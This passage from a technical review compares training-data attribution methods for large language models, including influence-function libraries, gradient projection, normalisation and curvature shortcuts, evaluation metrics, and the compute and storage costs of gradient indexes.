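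| Dot products, Kronfluence | 177 | 64.4 | out of memory | out of memory | 7B |
| Dot products, LogIX | 65.8 | 34.8 | 17.2 | out of memory | 32B |
| EK-FAC, dattri-LLM | 337 | 116 | 38.6 | 5.6 | 110B |
| EK-FAC, Bergson | 2.9 | 1.0 | out of memory | out of memory | 7B |
| EK-FAC, Kronfluence | 8.3 | 1.0 | out of memory | out of memory | 3B |
| EK-FAC, LogIX | 49.9 | 25.6 | 12.2 | out of memory | 32B |

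With K-FAC, the simpler version of EK-FAC, each library ran out of memory at the same model size as with EK-FAC. On average, dattri-LLM was 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor that completed the same task. Its lead shrinks as models grow, probably because the forward and backward passes, which every library has to run, take up most of the time on a large model. For EK-FAC, dattri-LLM was 6.8 times as fast at 0.5 billion parameters and 2.3 times as fast at 32 billion. For dot products at 110 billion, it was 1.4 times as fast.

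The largest model LogIX could run had 32 billion parameters, because it kept a whole copy of the model on each GPU and the next model was too big to fit. However, in a separate test with a batch size of one, LogIX needed less memory than dattri-LLM to run EK-FAC on the 32-billion-parameter model, using 70 GB compared with 122 GB.

dattri-LLM ran EK-FAC much faster than Bergson and Kronfluence largely because it did a smaller calculation. dattri-LLM and LogIX estimated curvature for the projected gradients, while Bergson and Kronfluence estimated it at full size. With 64 × 64 projections, EK-FAC needs 12,288 numbers per layer, or 2.4 million for all 196 layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. At full size, the feed-forward layers alone need about 37 billion numbers, or 148 GB at four bytes each. The full-size calculation also has to decompose matrices with 18,944 rows instead of 64.

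The short runs widen the gap further. On the 3-billion-parameter model, Kronfluence took about 8 seconds to score the 512 sequences with plain dot products and more than 8 minutes with EK-FAC. Nearly all of the extra time must have gone into estimating curvature, which is done only once per model. Searching a million sequences would take Kronfluence over four hours at its dot-product speed, so 8 more minutes for curvature would hardly matter. dattri-LLM's speed advantage would then be closer to 3 times than to the 116 times in the table. A real search would usually fit the curvature on more text, which takes longer but is still done only once.

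Liu and colleagues also compared the libraries more evenly on a single GPU, using Pythia-410M, 1,024 training sequences, one query and the same batch size for each. The table gives the running times in seconds.

| Method | dattri-LLM | LogIX | Bergson | Kronfluence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot products, projected | 41 | 68 | 39 | not supported |
| Dot products, full | 45 | out of memory | 53 | 50 |
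| EK-FAC, projected | 58 | 143 | not supported | not supported |
| EK-FAC, full | 223 | out of memory | 278 | 347 |

When all the libraries use full-size curvature, dattri-LLM has a much smaller lead, running 1.2 times as fast as Bergson and 1.6 times as fast as Kronfluence. Projecting the gradients makes dattri-LLM's own EK-FAC nearly four times as fast, which saves far more time than switching libraries. With 16 queries, Bergson's full-size EK-FAC slowed to 461 seconds while dattri-LLM's took 230, so the choice of library matters more when there are more queries.

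Quirke and colleagues tested how large a model each library could handle, and they ran EK-FAC on larger models than Liu and colleagues did in their benchmark. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, they completed EK-FAC on a 14-billion-parameter model with both Bergson and Kronfluence. The largest models in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues had 7 billion parameters with Bergson and 3 billion with Kronfluence. For dot products, Quirke and colleagues report reaching 72 billion parameters with Bergson and 32 billion with Kronfluence.

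Hardware explains little of this difference, because eight 80 GB A100s have only 13 per cent more memory in total (640 GB) than four H200s. Configuration probably matters more. Quirke and colleagues found that Kronfluence's function for setting up FSDP fails on models with frozen parameters, so they used a different tool. Liu and colleagues' results also varied with configuration. Kronfluence's dot products on the 14-billion-parameter model ran out of memory on four GPUs in the speed test, but fitted on one GPU, using 85 GB, in the test with a batch size of one.

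## Which shortcuts distort the scores

Speed tests don't measure whether faster scores are still accurate. Rank-32 query gradients and EOGP's one-bit storage change rankings fairly little, but word-overlap filters drop many influential documents. Other shortcuts change the scoring formula, and some ruin the results.

### Leaving out normalisation

TrackStar's influence score is the cosine of the angle between two processed gradients, one from the query and one from a training passage:

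$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{u_q\cdot u_i}{\lVert u_q\rVert\,\lVert u_i\rVert},\qquad u=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla\ell}{\sqrt V}.$$

$V$ contains an average squared gradient for each parameter, which the optimiser Adafactor already tracks during training. Dividing by $\sqrt V$ shrinks the entries of parameters whose gradients are usually large. $P$ is the random projection, and $R$ is a curvature matrix estimated from projected gradients. The last step, normalisation, divides each vector by its length. Dividing by the query's length doesn't affect the ranking, because that length is the same for every passage, but dividing by each passage's length affects it a great deal.

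A passage's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so long passages tend to have large gradients. Suppose the processed query gradient is (1, 0). A short sentence that states the fact has the vector (0.8, 0.6), and a long page about something else has (2, 20). Their dot products with the query are 0.8 and 2, so the page ranks first. After each passage's vector is scaled to unit length, the sentence scores 0.8 and the page about 0.1.

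Chang and colleagues tested each part of the formula on their 8-billion-parameter model, using 5,415 factual queries to search 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a sentence stating the fact always comes first.

| Division by $\sqrt V$ | Curvature matrix $R$ | Normalisation | Mean reciprocal rank | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
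| no | none | no | 0.064 | +0.35% |
| no | none | yes | 0.266 | +0.65% |
| no | from training data | yes | 0.290 | +0.85% |
| yes | none | yes | 0.300 | +0.71% |
| yes | from training data | yes | 0.295 | +0.87% |
| yes | mixed | yes | 0.365 | +0.90% |

Normalisation made the biggest difference, quadrupling the mean reciprocal rank and nearly doubling the tail-patch score. It mattered even more on C4, where passages can be up to 2,048 tokens long. Dividing by $\sqrt V$ without normalising or using a curvature matrix gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.003 and a tail-patch score of +0.04 per cent. Normalising the same vectors raised these to 0.252 and +1.95 per cent. Without normalisation, the top results were often long, irrelevant passages.

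Normalisation also changes what the score measures. A plain influence score estimates how much deleting a passage would change the answer, while a normalised score estimates that effect relative to the passage's effect on the model's overall loss. If the plain scores in the example were exact, deleting the long page would change the answer more than deleting the sentence. Someone looking for the source of a fact would still prefer the sentence, but someone predicting the effect of removing a group of documents needs plain scores, because normalised scores don't add up to a combined effect.

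This may be why TrackStar does worse in retraining tests. In the GPT-2 test by Li and colleagues, it had a lower LDS than LoGra with an index of the same size. Every training sequence had 512 tokens, so there was no length bias for normalisation to correct. TrackStar differs from LoGra in other ways too, so normalisation may not explain the whole gap.

Normalisation improves the tail-patch score, which is surprising because the score places no limit on how much a passage changes the rest of the model. If plain scores were accurate, the highest-scoring passages should have the largest effect. Chang and colleagues conclude that normalisation removes noise. Projection error grows with the length of the gradient, so among millions of candidates, some irrelevant passages with long gradients will score highly by chance. The test may also favour normalised scores because Adafactor, in its standard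 form, limits the size of each update, so a passage with a huge gradient can't move the model proportionally further.

Normalisation doesn't remove every bad result. For a query about the language of "Présent", TrackStar's third result was a web page that repeats "Sorry, this entry is only available in English and All Languages" many times. Repeating a sentence makes the gradient longer without changing its direction much, so dividing by the gradient's length barely lowers the score.

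The researchers who studied the 52-billion-parameter model used plain scores and filtered out suspicious results differently. They split each sequence's influence into contributions from its tokens, then divided the square root of the sum of the squared contributions by the sum of their absolute values. Two tokens contributing 9 and 1 give a ratio of 0.91, while 100 tokens contributing equally give 0.1. The researchers marked sequences with a ratio above 2/3 as spurious because these often looked irrelevant to the query, but they could not tell whether the sequences were errors or had a real influence.

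### Fitting the curvature matrix to the task

The last row of the table uses a curvature matrix designed for the task. All the factual queries follow templates such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", so their gradients have a large component in common. Passages that resemble the template can then rank highly for many unrelated queries. Chang and colleagues reduced this effect by mixing two curvature matrices:

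$$R=\mu R_{\text{eval}}+(1-\mu)R_{\text{train}}.$$

$R_{\text{eval}}$ was estimated from the queries and $R_{\text{train}}$ from the training data. Multiplying by $R^{-1/2}$ shrinks the directions that are large in most query gradients, because those directions have large values in $R_{\text{eval}}$.

Suppose the three components of a gradient represent the template, the fact in question and some other fact. The query's gradient is (10, 1, 0). Passage A follows the template but states the other fact, so its gradient is (3, 0, 1). Passage B states the fact in question in different words, so its gradient is (1, 3, 0). Their cosines with the query are 0.94 and 0.41, so A ranks higher. If the mixed matrix has a value of 100 for the template and 1 for each fact, it divides the first component of all three gradients by 10. The cosines become 0.20 and 0.73, so B ranks higher.

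Using $R_{\text{eval}}$ alone would exaggerate directions that are rare among the queries, and with few queries the matrix might have no inverse. The researchers chose $\mu$ so that the mixture shrinks roughly the top 1,000 of the 65,536 directions. This gave $\mu = 0.90$ for the Wikipedia sentences and $\mu = 0.99$ for C4, where longer passages have larger gradients and therefore a larger $R_{\text{train}}$.

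Mixing raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.295 to 0.365 but the tail-patch score only from 0.87 to 0.90 per cent, so it seems to help more with finding relevant sentences than influential ones. Mixing also makes a query's scores depend on the other queries used to estimate $R_{\text{eval}}$. It requires deciding which shared features count as irrelevant, a choice Chang and colleagues acknowledge is somewhat subjective.

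### Leaving out curvature

Without a curvature matrix, the influence score becomes a plain dot product. How much this matters depends on the test. Leaving out the matrix cut the LDS by four-fifths on GPT-2, but Li and colleagues found that it cut the tail-patch score by only a quarter on OLMo-3-7B, from 0.546 to 0.411 per cent.

The two tests probably differ because they measure different things. After one small step of plain gradient descent on a training example, the query's log-probability changes by roughly the step size times the dot product of the two gradients, with no curvature term. Optimisers such as Adam and Adafactor also rescale each parameter's update using its past gradients, but they don't use a full curvature matrix. The effect of a tail-patch step is therefore close to what a dot product predicts.

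LDS compares models trained on different halves of the data. A plain dot product gives the most weight to directions in which most training examples have large gradients. A model can learn what those directions represent from either half, so they help little in predicting how the models will differ.

The 52-billion-parameter study also compared EK-FAC with dot products on a model with 810 million parameters. For five queries, the researchers trained the model further with extra weight on one sequence and a penalty for moving far from its original state. Damped influence functions approximate the effect of this training. EK-FAC scores correlated better with the measured changes than dot products. EK-FAC's top sequences also shared words with the query, while the top sequences by dot product had no noticeable connection to it.

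In the TrackStar ablation, dividing by $\sqrt V$ helped about as much as using the curvature matrix from the training data, and doing both added little. This makes sense because $V$ estimates the curvature matrix's diagonal. When a full matrix is too large to store, dividing by $\sqrt V$ can therefore give some of the same benefit, using statistics that the optimiser already keeps, if the model's developers saved them.

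Methods that avoid gradients altogether work much worse. Li and colleagues also ranked training examples by how similar their final hidden states were to the query's. The ranking took only 7 seconds for 1,000 queries on OLMo-3-7B, but its tail-patch score was 0.144 per cent, and on GPT-2 its LDS was 0.010, barely above zero.

### Using only some of the layers

Many early studies computed influence only for the last layer. This saves a lot of computation because the backward pass starts at the output and can stop almost immediately. The shortcut would be reasonable if the last layer's scores resembled those of the whole network.

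In the 52-billion-parameter model, influence was spread about evenly across the layers on average. The researchers took the 500 most influential sequences for each of 50 queries, divided the network into nine blocks of layers, and found that each block contributed about equally. Individual queries varied more, with influence concentrated in the upper layers for simple facts and memorised quotations, and in the middle layers for mathematics, code and translation.

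The choice of layers also changed the kind of text that ranked highest. For a role-play query about a superintelligent AI, the top sequence for the upper third of the network was about companies that "survive and thrive" in a changing market, while the top sequence for the middle third was an essay on why a robot told to fetch coffee might disable its own off switch. For a query about how inflation is measured, the top sequence for the upper layers was about the Consumer Price Index, which was the answer, while the one for the middle layers was about other economic indicators and did not mention the index.

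This test probably understates the differences, because the researchers reranked only the 10,000 sequences with the highest scores across all layers. A sequence that scored high in only one third of the network might not have been among them.

Using gradients from only the upper layers saves the most computation, but the search then mostly returns text that shares words with the query. Computing gradients for the middle layers requires running the backward pass through all the layers above them.

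The same study computed scores only for the feed-forward weights and treated the attention weights as fixed. The researchers did this because most of the parameters are in the feed-forward layers and earlier work had located factual knowledge there. They expected to miss some influence but did not measure how much. TrackStar includes every parameter except the token embeddings.

### Cutting the projection dimension

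A smaller projection saves storage but discards information. In Chang and colleagues' tests, 65,536 numbers per passage were nearly enough for models with up to a billion parameters, but not for the 8-billion-parameter model, whose scores were still improving at that size. They suspect that factual queries need unusually many dimensions because a model stores separate facts about a great many people and places.

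A projection that is large enough for a small model can be too small for a large one. Liu and colleagues retrained three models with individual training sequences removed, then correlated the measured changes in loss with EK-FAC scores. They tested EK-FAC with full-size gradients and with each layer's gradient projected to 64 × 64 numbers. The times are for scoring 64 queries.

| Model | Correlation, full size | Correlation, projected | Time, full size | Time, projected |
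|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.664 | 0.699 | 17 s | 15 s |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.434 | 0.420 | 447 s | 50 s |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.402 | 0.303 | 3,444 s | 126 s |

Projection did no harm on GPT-2, but on OLMo-3-7B it lowered the correlation by a quarter while giving a 27-fold speedup. A projection to 64 × 64 numbers keeps one number for every 576 weights in GPT-2's feed-forward layers, but only one for every 11,008 in OLMo-3-7B's largest layers. Engineers who test a projection on a small model should therefore check it again on the large one.

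### Testing on too few candidates

A method that does well on a small test can fail on a large one. In a replication by Chang and colleagues, TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when it had to pick out the right sentences from 300 distractors per query. Over all 19.6 million sentences, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.001 and its tail-patch score was slightly negative.

Part of the drop comes from the size of the search. A sentence that scores higher than 99.9 per cent of the others will usually rank first or second among 300 sentences, but about 19,600th among 19.6 million.

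The researchers traced most of the problem to two features of TRAK. One is the lack of normalisation. The other is that TRAK uses gradients of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ instead of the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The two gradients are related by

$$\nabla(-\log p)=-(1-p)\,\nabla\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

TRAK adds up the gradients of all the tokens and multiplies the total by one minus the average probability. Multiplying each token's gradient by one minus that token's own probability before adding them up would give the loss gradient, apart from its sign.

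Multiplying TRAK's gradients for all the tokens in a sentence by the same number gives far too much weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. Suppose a sentence has two tokens, which the model predicts with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5. TRAK's gradient is 100 times the loss gradient for the first token and twice the loss gradient for the second. Multiplying both by the same number leaves the first token with 50 times as much weight relative to the second as it should have, although the model has almost nothing left to learn from the first.

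Applying the correction to each token separately raised TRAK's mean reciprocal rank from 0.001 to 0.122. When Chang and colleagues combined this correction with normalisation, curvature and division by $\sqrt V$, TRAK's function scored 0.293, about the same as the ordinary loss at 0.295. The error was therefore in how TRAK combined the tokens. A test designed for classifiers could not have revealed it, because classifiers make only one prediction per example.

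### How far to trust the yardsticks

EK-FAC had the highest LDS in the GPT-2 test by Li and colleagues, at only 0.39. Models trained on the same data with different random seeds give different answers. No influence score can predict that variation, which limits how high the LDS can go, so 0.39 does not mean that EK-FAC captures only 39 per cent of the truth. If random variation accounted for half the variance in the measured outputs, even perfect predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.71. The researchers reduced this noise by training five models on each subset and averaging their outputs.

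LDS also depends on the influence scores of the whole training set, but most users read only the top results, so a method can improve its LDS without improving the results they read. For example, LoRIF's most accurate version had a higher LDS than LoGra. To compare the top results for ten queries, Li and colleagues removed the 128 training sequences that each method ranked highest and retrained GPT-2. Perplexity on the queries rose by 0.87 with LoRIF and 0.90 with LoGra, a difference well within the margin of error. LoRIF had a clear lead only when they removed the top quarter of the data, which raised perplexity by 13.1 with LoRIF and 12.7 with LoGra.

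The same experiment gives good evidence that both methods' scores reflect real effects of the training data. Removing the quarter of the data with the lowest scores lowered perplexity on the queries by more than 4, even though the model trained on less data for fewer steps.

Tail-patch scores measure the effect of training on an example at the very end, when the model may already have learned the answer, so they are a poor guide to how much the example mattered during the original training. TrackStar's top sentences raised the correct answer's probability by an average of 1.42 per cent for facts the model had got wrong and 0.69 per cent for facts it had got right. The methods ranked in much the same order in both groups, so tail-patch scores are still useful for comparing methods on the same queries.

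On GPT-2, Li and colleagues found that methods with a higher LDS also had higher tail-patch scores, with hidden-state similarity as the main exception. This supports using tail-patch scores to compare gradient methods on models too large to retrain, but the OLMo-3-7B result suggests that these scores understate the value of curvature.

Measuring agreement with full EK-FAC is another substitute for retraining. Heo and colleagues chose EK-FAC as the reference because it did best in their GPT-2 retraining tests among the methods that scale to billions of parameters. Agreement with EK-FAC tracked LDS closely, but they tested this only on compressed approximations of influence scores. A method more accurate than EK-FAC would rank examples differently and so score lower on agreement.

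### Retraining billion-parameter models

Such methods exist, at least for short training runs. An influence function uses only the finished model, but each example affects training at a particular step, and later updates can strengthen or weaken its effect. Suppose a model has one parameter, its loss has a curvature of 1, and gradient descent uses a learning rate of 0.1. Any change to the parameter then shrinks by a tenth at every later step. A change from an example used one step before the end keeps 90 per cent of its size, while a change from an example used ten steps before the end keeps only 35 per cent. An influence function would give both examples the same score.

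Trajectory-based methods follow these effects through the training run. AdamW-influence carries each example's update through the remaining AdamW steps. MAGIC replays the run and differentiates the final loss through every step. SOURCE divides the run into segments and uses a few checkpoints from each.

Liu and colleagues tested these methods by training three pretrained models for 16 more updates on 512 short sequences. They repeated each run 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time, and measured the change in loss on 64 other sequences. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured changes. A dash means the method ran out of GPU memory or disk space.

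| Method | Uses the training path | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, all entries | yes | 0.845 | – | – |
| MAGIC | yes | 0.833 | – | – |
| SOURCE | yes | 0.773 | 0.275 | – |
| AdamW-influence, masks of 8,192 entries per layer | yes | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| EK-FAC, full size | no | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
| TrackStar | no | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 |

Even with most gradient entries discarded, AdamW-influence was far more accurate than full-size EK-FAC on the two larger models. It was also faster, taking 170 seconds on OLMo-3-7B compared with 3,444 for EK-FAC. However, it needs information recorded during training, so it can't be used on a model whose developers released only the final weights. SOURCE also follows the training path, but on Qwen2.5-1.5B it took nearly eight hours and was less accurate than EK-FAC.

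The gap between EK-FAC and AdamW-influence has more than one cause. AdamW-influence accounts for the optimiser as well as the order of the data, and the short run puts influence functions at a disadvantage. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, giving an example extra weight for $T$ steps moves the model along a direction of curvature $c$ in proportion to

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta c)^T}{c}.$$

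After many steps, this approaches $1/c$, the factor in an undamped influence function. After only 16 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, the value is 0.08 for a curvature of 10 and 0.16 for a curvature of 0.1. The model moves only twice as far along the flat direction as along the curved one, while an undamped influence function predicts 100 times as far. EK-FAC's damping reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

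The results are therefore most relevant to short fine-tuning runs. Pretraining takes many thousands of updates, which give the model more time to move along flat directions but also give later data more time to overwrite the effects of early examples. The test ranked only 50 randomly chosen sequences, so it doesn't show which method would best find the most influential documents among millions.

The correlations are high partly because Liu and colleagues removed nearly all randomness. Every repeat started from the same weights and used the same data order, so the test measured what each sequence did in one particular run. Li and colleagues averaged leave-one-out effects over 50 random seeds, and the best correlation in their test was 0.397. Trajectory-based methods are suited to explaining why a particular model turned out as it did. Their advantage may be smaller for predicting what a document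 would do in a new training run, where the data order will differ.

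## Compute and storage budgets reported so far

Published budgets for influence queries have large gaps. The table covers five systems, with two runs for LoRIF. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from published ones, and a dash marks one the paper does not report.

| System | Model | Data covered | Queries | Hardware | One-time build | Index size | Per example | Time per query batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
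| EK-FAC with query batching | 52B | 10M+ sequences, 5B tokens | 50 in one analysis | – | Curvature fit, time – | No index | Nothing stored | One full pass, time – |
| LoGra | 8B | 2M sequences*, 1B tokens | 256 | One A100 | 59 h* | 3.5 TB | 1.8 MB* | 1.8 h* |
| TrackStar | 8B | 365M passages, 160B tokens | 5,415 | – | – | 87 TB | 262 KB* | – |
| LoRIF | 7B | 2.2M examples | 1,000 | One H200 | 72 h | 647 GiB | 316 KB* | 470 s |
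| LoRIF | 70B | 3.8M examples | 1,000 | Two H200s to build | 200 h | 1,335 GiB | 377 KB* | 844 s |
| EOGP | 32B | 1,000 examples | 100 | One B200 | 0.247 s per example, plus 18.4 min | 0.1 GB*, plus 481 GB of shared matrices | 115.6 KB | 60 s |

By a rough estimate, computing the gradients for the 5.1 billion tokens in the 52-billion-parameter study would take around 3,000 GPU-hours, not counting the comparisons with the queries. This assumes six operations per parameter per token, or about $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ operations in total, and an A100 running at half its peak speed, which does about 150 trillion operations per second.

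### LoGra's 6,500-fold speedup

Choe and colleagues report that LoGra scores training examples almost 6,500 times as fast as EK-FAC. They measured both methods with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one A100, searching a billion tokens of web text.

| | EK-FAC | LoGra, small batches | LoGra, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time stage, tokens per second | 1,740, then 419 | 3,430 | 4,696 |
| GPU memory in that stage | 71 GB, then 80 GB | 23 GB | 79 GB |
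| Disk space | 89 GB | 3.5 TB | 3.5 TB |
| Training examples × queries per scoring batch | 4 × 4 | 256 × 4 | 256 × 256 |
| Pairs scored per second | 12.2 | 1,600 | 79,004 |

In the one-time stage, LoGra computes, projects and saves the training gradients. It processes 4,696 tokens per second, so a billion tokens take 59 hours. EK-FAC only fits its curvature statistics in this stage, in two steps that run at different speeds.

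The sequences in this run almost certainly had 512 tokens, as in the paper's GPT-2 tests, although the paper does not state their length. Choe and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 GPU-hours to score the whole dataset for 256 queries. At 12.2 pairs per second, that is enough time for 496 million pairs, or 1.94 million sequences per query. Dividing the dataset's one billion tokens by 1.94 million gives 516 tokens per sequence. At 512 tokens each, the dataset contains about 1.95 million sequences, and LoGra scores all of them for 256 queries in 1 hour 45 minutes.

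The paper is also inconsistent about numerical precision. It reports half precision for these timings, but its appendix lists tf32, a slower format, for all the large-model experiments. The timings fit half precision better. LoGra skips the gradients of the original weights, so it needs about four operations per parameter per token instead of six, and 4,696 tokens per second comes to roughly 150 trillion operations per second. That is about half of an A100's peak speed in half precision but nearly all of its peak in tf32, and real programs don't get that close to the peak.

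The 6,500-fold figure is the ratio of 79,004 to 12.2, which leaves out the 59 hours LoGra takes to build the index. With those hours included, LoGra takes 61 hours for the first 256 queries and EK-FAC takes 11,300 hours, about 185 times as long.

Most of the remaining gap comes from the baseline's batch size. EK-FAC handled only four queries at a time, so 256 queries took 64 passes through the data. One pass takes about 178 hours. If all 256 queries fit in memory together, EK-FAC would need only one pass.

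| GPU-hours | LoGra | EK-FAC, 4 queries per pass | EK-FAC, 256 queries per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the index | 59 | 0 | 0 |
| Scoring the first 256 queries | 1.8 | 11,300 | 178 |
| Total for the first 256 queries | 61 | 11,300 | 178 |
| Each further 256 queries | 1.8 | 11,300 | 178 |

With a single pass, LoGra's advantage shrinks to about threefold on the first 256 queries but remains about 100-fold on every later batch.

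The low-rank query compression from the 52-billion-parameter study would make the single pass possible. For the feed-forward layers of Llama 3 8B, rank-32 factors take about 113 MB per query, or 29 GB for 256 queries. The model's weights take another 16 GB, leaving about 35 GB of an 80 GB GPU for everything else.

The 178 hours are only a rough guide to how long such a pass would take. Comparing each training gradient with 256 compressed queries could take nearly as much arithmetic as computing the gradient. But the baseline processed only about 1,560 tokens per second, a third of LoGra's speed on the same GPU, so a better implementation would have time for the comparisons within the 178 hours.

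These totals leave out EK-FAC's curvature fit, for which Choe and colleagues give speeds but no total time. Fitting on the whole billion tokens would take over 800 hours, and fitting on 100,000 sequences, the number Ruis and colleagues used, would take about 42.

### TrackStar's 87 terabytes

TrackStar has by far the largest index in the table, and its size is easy to check. Chang and colleagues stored 65,536 numbers for each of 365 million passages. At four bytes per number,

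$$365{,}000{,}000 \times 65{,}536 \times 4 \approx 95.7 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}.$$

This is 95.7 TB in decimal units, or 87.0 TB in binary units, where a terabyte is $2^{40}$ bytes. The reported 87 TB therefore matches if the researchers stored 32-bit numbers and counted in binary units.

TrackStar's index takes about 600 bytes per token, compared with 3,500 for LoGra's, because TrackStar projects several neighbouring layers together while LoGra keeps 4,096 numbers for every layer. At LoGra's rate, an index of TrackStar's corpus would take up 560 TB.

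Chang and colleagues do not report how long the index took to build. An A100 working at LoGra's speed would need about 9,500 hours to process 160 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, computing the gradients takes half as much computation as pretraining the model, because pretraining went through the same text twice.

### Build times on newer GPUs

The form of the index had little effect on total build time when Li and colleagues built eight indexes on OLMo-3-7B with LoGra and LoRIF. The indexes ranged from 81 GiB to 1,639 GiB. Computing and storing the gradients took between 67 and 70 hours for each index, and preparing the curvature added between 2 minutes and 2 hours.

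For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus, building the LoGra index on two H200s took 180 hours, and building the two LoRIF indexes on the same number of GPUs took 186 and 200 hours. The longest build therefore used 400 GPU-hours. It covered fewer than 2 billion tokens because Li and colleagues truncated every example to 512 tokens to save computation. As a result, these indexes omit any influence from later parts of longer examples.

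Heo and colleagues timed EOGP on a single B200, a newer GPU, with documents of about 500 tokens. The last two columns show figures extrapolated to a million examples.

| Model | EOGP, seconds per example | LoGra, seconds per example | EOGP, hours per million | EOGP index per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.056 | 0.058 | 16 | 29 GB |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.100 | 0.132 | 28 | 58 GB |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.147 | 0.166 | 41 | 72 GB |
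| OLMo 2 32B | 0.247 | 0.278 | 69 | 116 GB |

For the 32-billion-parameter model, EOGP also needs 18.4 minutes to fit its PCA correction, which hardly changes the total of 69 hours. The timings exclude the EK-FAC fit, which must be done first. The gradient stage was timed on only 40 documents per model, so a long run could be slower, for instance if the disk is too slow.

Building the index involves writing far more data to disk than the finished index contains. Before applying the correction, EOGP writes 262,144 half-precision numbers per module to disk. With 448 modules, this comes to 235 MB per example, about 2,000 times the size of the final record. Heo and colleagues process around 11,000 documents at a time, so each batch needs about 2.6 TB of temporary space.

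EOGP took 60 seconds to score 100 queries against 1,000 examples, and would probably take a few minutes to score them against a million. The 60 seconds include loading 481 GB of correction matrices, which has to happen only once per batch of queries, and reading a million compressed examples would add only 116 GB. Scaling the 60 seconds in proportion to the number of examples would give 17 hours, which is too high because it counts the loading 1,000 times.

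These budgets exclude checking that the scores are right, which can take much more compute than producing them. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how small language models learn grammar, used 190 hours on L40S GPUs to fit EK-FAC and compute influence scores. The study also used about 5,700 hours on H100s, which are faster, to train 275 models, mostly to test the scores by retraining.

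### When an index pays for itself

Let $R$ be the cost of one recompute pass, $B$ the cost of building the index, $Q$ the cost of scanning it once, and $S$ the cost of storing it for as long as anyone needs it. After $n$ passes, recomputing has cost $nR$ and the index has cost $B+S+nQ$. The index is cheaper when

$$n>\frac{B+S}{R-Q}.$$

Choe and colleagues quote cloud prices of about $4 per hour for an A100 and $0.03 per hour for a terabyte of storage. At these prices, building their index costs $237, scanning it for 256 queries costs $7, and storing it costs about $77 a month or $920 a year. After about three months, storing the index has cost more than building it.

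A recompute pass with the EK-FAC baseline takes 178 hours and costs $712. A pass as fast as LoGra's build would take 59 hours and cost $237. The table gives the number of passes at which the index becomes cheaper than recomputing.

| Index kept for | Against a 178-hour pass | Against a 59-hour pass |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1 | 2 |
| One year | 2 | 6 |
| Three years | 5 | 14 |

The rule is based on the number of passes, not the number of queries. At 256 queries per pass, a thousand queries prepared in advance take four passes, while ten follow-up queries run on ten different days take ten. Each new checkpoint requires its own passes.

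Compression changes the result for long storage periods. If LoGra's index were a twentieth of its size, as LoRIF's was in one comparison on OLMo-3-7B, a year of storage would cost $46 and the index would break even at the second pass, even against the faster recompute design. However, the formula does not account for accuracy, and a recompute pass can use uncompressed training gradients.

The quoted storage price, about $22 per terabyte per month, is also low for disks that can supply data to a GPU at full speed. Using such disks would raise $S$, and using slower ones would raise $Q$.

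Li and colleagues use a similar calculation to compare two kinds of index, LoRIF and LoGra. LoRIF takes longer to build but less time to search, so it saves time overall only after enough batches of queries. On OLMo-3-7B, the more accurate LoRIF index took 4 hours longer to build and saved 312 seconds per batch of 1,000 queries, so it broke even after 46 batches. On Apertus-70B, the smaller LoRIF index broke even after 25 batches and the larger one after 295, or nearly 300,000 queries. Few research projects run that many queries, so the main reasons to choose the larger LoRIF index over LoGra are its better scores and smaller size, rather than its faster searches.

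### Trillions of tokens

No run in the table covers close to the full training data of a current model. Llama 3's pretraining data has about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 100 times as many as TrackStar's corpus and 15,000 times as many as LoGra's. Yu and colleagues found that the running time of every gradient method they tested grew roughly in proportion to the number of candidate documents, so scaling up the smaller runs is a reasonable way to estimate the cost of a full one. The table does this for an 8-billion-parameter model, using LoGra's build speed and the prices above. The EOGP row uses EOGP's figure for OLMo 2 7B and assumes 512 tokens per example.

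| | 1 billion tokens | 160 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100-hours to compute the gradients | 59 | 9,500 | 890,000 |
| Price of those hours | $240 | $38,000 | $3.5 million |
| Index at LoGra's size per token | 3.5 TB | 560 TB | 52.5 PB |
| Index at TrackStar's size per token | 0.6 TB | 96 TB | 9 PB |
| Index at EOGP's size per token | 0.1 TB | 18 TB | 1.7 PB |

A thousand A100s would build the index for 15 trillion tokens in about 37 days. Storing it for a year would cost about $14 million at LoGra's size, $2.4 million at TrackStar's and $450,000 at EOGP's. The three indexes would not be equally accurate, and at this model size Heo and colleagues tested EOGP only on fine-tuning data.

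Searching would also become expensive. LoGra's 1-hour-45-minute scan would grow to about 26,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $105,000, for each batch of 256 queries. A smaller index would reduce this cost.

The number of passes that justifies building an index is still about the same for 15 trillion tokens as for 1 billion, because the costs of building, scanning, storing and recomputing all grow in proportion to the corpus. A wrong guess, however, costs a few hundred dollars at 1 billion tokens and several million at 15 trillion.

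Choe and colleagues write that storage, not compute, limited them to a billion tokens, and that with a petabyte of disk they could easily have covered more than 100 billion. Their figures support this. An index for 100 billion tokens would take 350 TB and about 5,900 A100-hours, or two months on the four GPUs they had. An index for 15 trillion tokens would take the same GPUs 25 years.

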